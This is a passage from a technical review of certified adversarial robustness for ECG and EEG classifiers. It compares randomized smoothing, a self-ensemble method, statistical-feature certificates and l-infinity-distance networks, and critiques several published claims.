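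A radius that large would also cover changes that ought to alter the diagnosis, because a small change across the whole recording can have the same ℓ2 norm as a decisive change in a few places. If each P wave is half a sine wave, 0.1 mV high and a tenth of a second long, erasing it from seven of the ten heartbeats is a change with an ℓ2 norm of 1.3 mV. A classifier certified to 1.4 mV would have to give the same answer with and without those waves, although missing P waves are part of the evidence for AF.

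EEG trials can be harder still because they have many channels. A trial with 22 electrodes and 1,000 time points has 22,000 values. Covering even the smallest budget in the ABAT tests, 0.01 standard deviations at every value, would require noise about 0.64 times the signal's standard deviation.

The certificate covers only the numbers the software adds noise to. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) shows that smoothing a waveform and smoothing features computed from it give different guarantees, and recommends reporting the radius relative to the signal's scale. If an ECG system adds noise after rescaling each recording, its radius has no fixed value in millivolts. An attacker who alters the raw recording can also change the mean and standard deviation used for rescaling. An attack that reorders genuine heartbeats, like ConformalShift, can make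 a very large ℓ2 change without altering any heartbeat's shape.

### A cheaper ensemble for time series

Averaging several networks can raise p, and therefore the radius, because their random errors partly cancel. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, get a similar effect from one network. During training, they add noise to each series and set about 10% of its time points to zero. To classify a series, they make a thousand noisy copies, apply five fixed masks to each copy, average the network's five outputs for that copy and count the average as one vote.

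Training the self-ensemble takes about as long as training one ordinary network, or a fifth as long as training five. Certifying each series still requires running the network 5,000 times. The table gives the average certified radius for a convolutional network, with accuracy in brackets. The self-ensemble in the table blanks out whole segments instead of single points.

| Dataset and noise level | One network | Five networks | Self-ensemble |
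|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration, σ = 0.1 | 0.144 (82.1%) | 0.162 (82.0%) | 0.146 (81.0%) |
| ChlorineConcentration, σ = 0.4 | 0.243 (59.5%) | 0.361 (61.7%) | 0.540 (60.4%) |
| ChlorineConcentration, σ = 1.6 | 3.228 (54.8%) | 3.654 (54.7%) | 3.752 (54.5%) |
| CricketX, σ = 0.1 | 0.230 (82.3%) | 0.236 (85.4%) | 0.232 (84.4%) |
| CricketX, σ = 0.4 | 0.814 (83.1%) | 0.862 (84.6%) | 0.874 (81.5%) |
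| CricketX, σ = 1.6 | 2.078 (78.5%) | 2.182 (78.7%) | 2.182 (74.4%) |

On ChlorineConcentration at σ = 0.4, the self-ensemble more than doubled the radius of a single network. The much larger radii at σ = 1.6 are probably worthless. They are close to the limit of about 4 for 1,000 copies, and accuracy settled near 55% for every method and type of network. Both results suggest that the networks were robust only because they gave almost every series the same label, whatever the input.

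Certified accuracy at each radius is a better measure, but Dong and colleagues show it only as curves. On ChlorineConcentration, the self-ensemble kept its accuracy over the widest range of radii, followed by the five networks and then the single one. The ranking was the same under small PGD attacks at σ = 0.4. Attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 fooled the single network on 55% of series and the self-ensemble on about 25%. Attacks with a budget of 1.0, which exceeds the average certified radius, fooled the self-ensemble on 84% to 87%.

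Masking can also do harm. On a simulated dataset, blanking out single points cut accuracy from 99.7% to 84.0% at σ = 0.4 and reduced the radius. Dong and colleagues advise against masks for recurrent networks because these are sensitive to missing values, which would rule out masking for the LSTMs in the glucose studies.

None of the six datasets is medical. One comes from chlorine sensors, three record movements and two are simulated. Their series are also short, with at most 300 samples. The self-ensemble's radius of 0.874 on CricketX allows a change of 0.05 per sample when spread evenly over 300 samples. The same radius would allow 0.012 per sample over a 5,000-sample ECG.

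### Certifying statistical features

Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, argue that ℓ2 and per-sample limits are poorly suited to time series. In the ChlorineConcentration dataset, they found series from different classes that were at most 0.3 apart in ℓ2 distance, about the size of the changes FGSM made. They propose instead certifying that a classifier's prediction stays the same for any signal whose mean, standard deviation, skewness (how lopsided its values are) and root mean square stay within a bound δ of the original's.

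No useful classifier could meet this guarantee as worded, because these features ignore the order of the samples. Shuffling an ECG's samples at random leaves every feature unchanged, so the classifier would have to give the shuffled signal the same diagnosis.

The proof covers much less, only a baseline shift with added noise. It compares the classifier's votes under two kinds of Gaussian noise, one with zero mean and one with a constant offset μ in each channel, and gives a bound on μ below which the top label cannot change. A classifier that first subtracts each channel's mean is already immune to a constant offset of any size.

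The formula for the bound also appears to contain an error. The bound depends on the Rényi divergence, which measures how different the two noise distributions are. For a single value with noise variance v, the divergence of order α is α · μ² / (2v), but the published proof multiplies by v instead of dividing. The bound therefore shrinks as the noise grows, the opposite of Cohen and colleagues' result, and at v = 0.1 it is ten times too large. The algorithm also ignores sampling error in the observed share of votes. The certified results are unreliable until both problems are corrected, and none of them concerns ECG or EEG.

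### Networks with a built-in limit

The ℓ∞-distance layers used in CASLCNet can give a guarantee for each sample, which is how most ECG attacks state their budget. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, built whole networks from them. Because these layers never amplify a change, altering each sample by at most ε can shrink the gap between the top score and the runner-up by at most 2ε. The answer therefore stays the same as long as

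ε < gap / 2.

Suppose the input is in millivolts and the scores for "normal" and AF differ by 0.06. The certificate then covers any change of less than 0.03 mV per sample, even if every sample changes, for a recording of any length. Computing it takes one run of the network and involves no sampling error.

Low accuracy is the main obstacle. Zhang and colleagues' networks, with two ordinary layers on top, reached a certified accuracy of 93.09% on handwritten digits but only 35.42% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. PGD adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under attack at that budget, although that figure is an upper limit on its robust accuracy. The certified networks are also hard to train, because only a few weights receive a gradient at each step.

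Training a network made entirely of these layers, unlike CASLCNet, on single-lead ECGs would show how much accuracy a guarantee in millivolts costs.

### The claim that CPR matches certified robustness

Jia and Liao write that CPR matches the certified robustness of randomised smoothing. Their evidence is that both methods had the same F1 score under SAP. They report no certified radius for either.

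Smoothing's score also fell under SAP, so the attack changed some of its answers. Apart from sampling errors, an attack can do this only by changing the signal by more than the certified radius, so at least part of the comparison was outside the range that smoothing guarantees. Within that range, no attack can change smoothing's answer, but a better attack could still lower CPR's score.

A fair comparison would report the share of recordings that smoothing classifies correctly and certifies at a given ℓ2 radius in millivolts, alongside CPR's accuracy under an adaptive attack with the same ℓ2 budget. If the two figures were equal, smoothing would still have the stronger result, because its figure would be a lower bound on robust accuracy and CPR's would be an upper bound.
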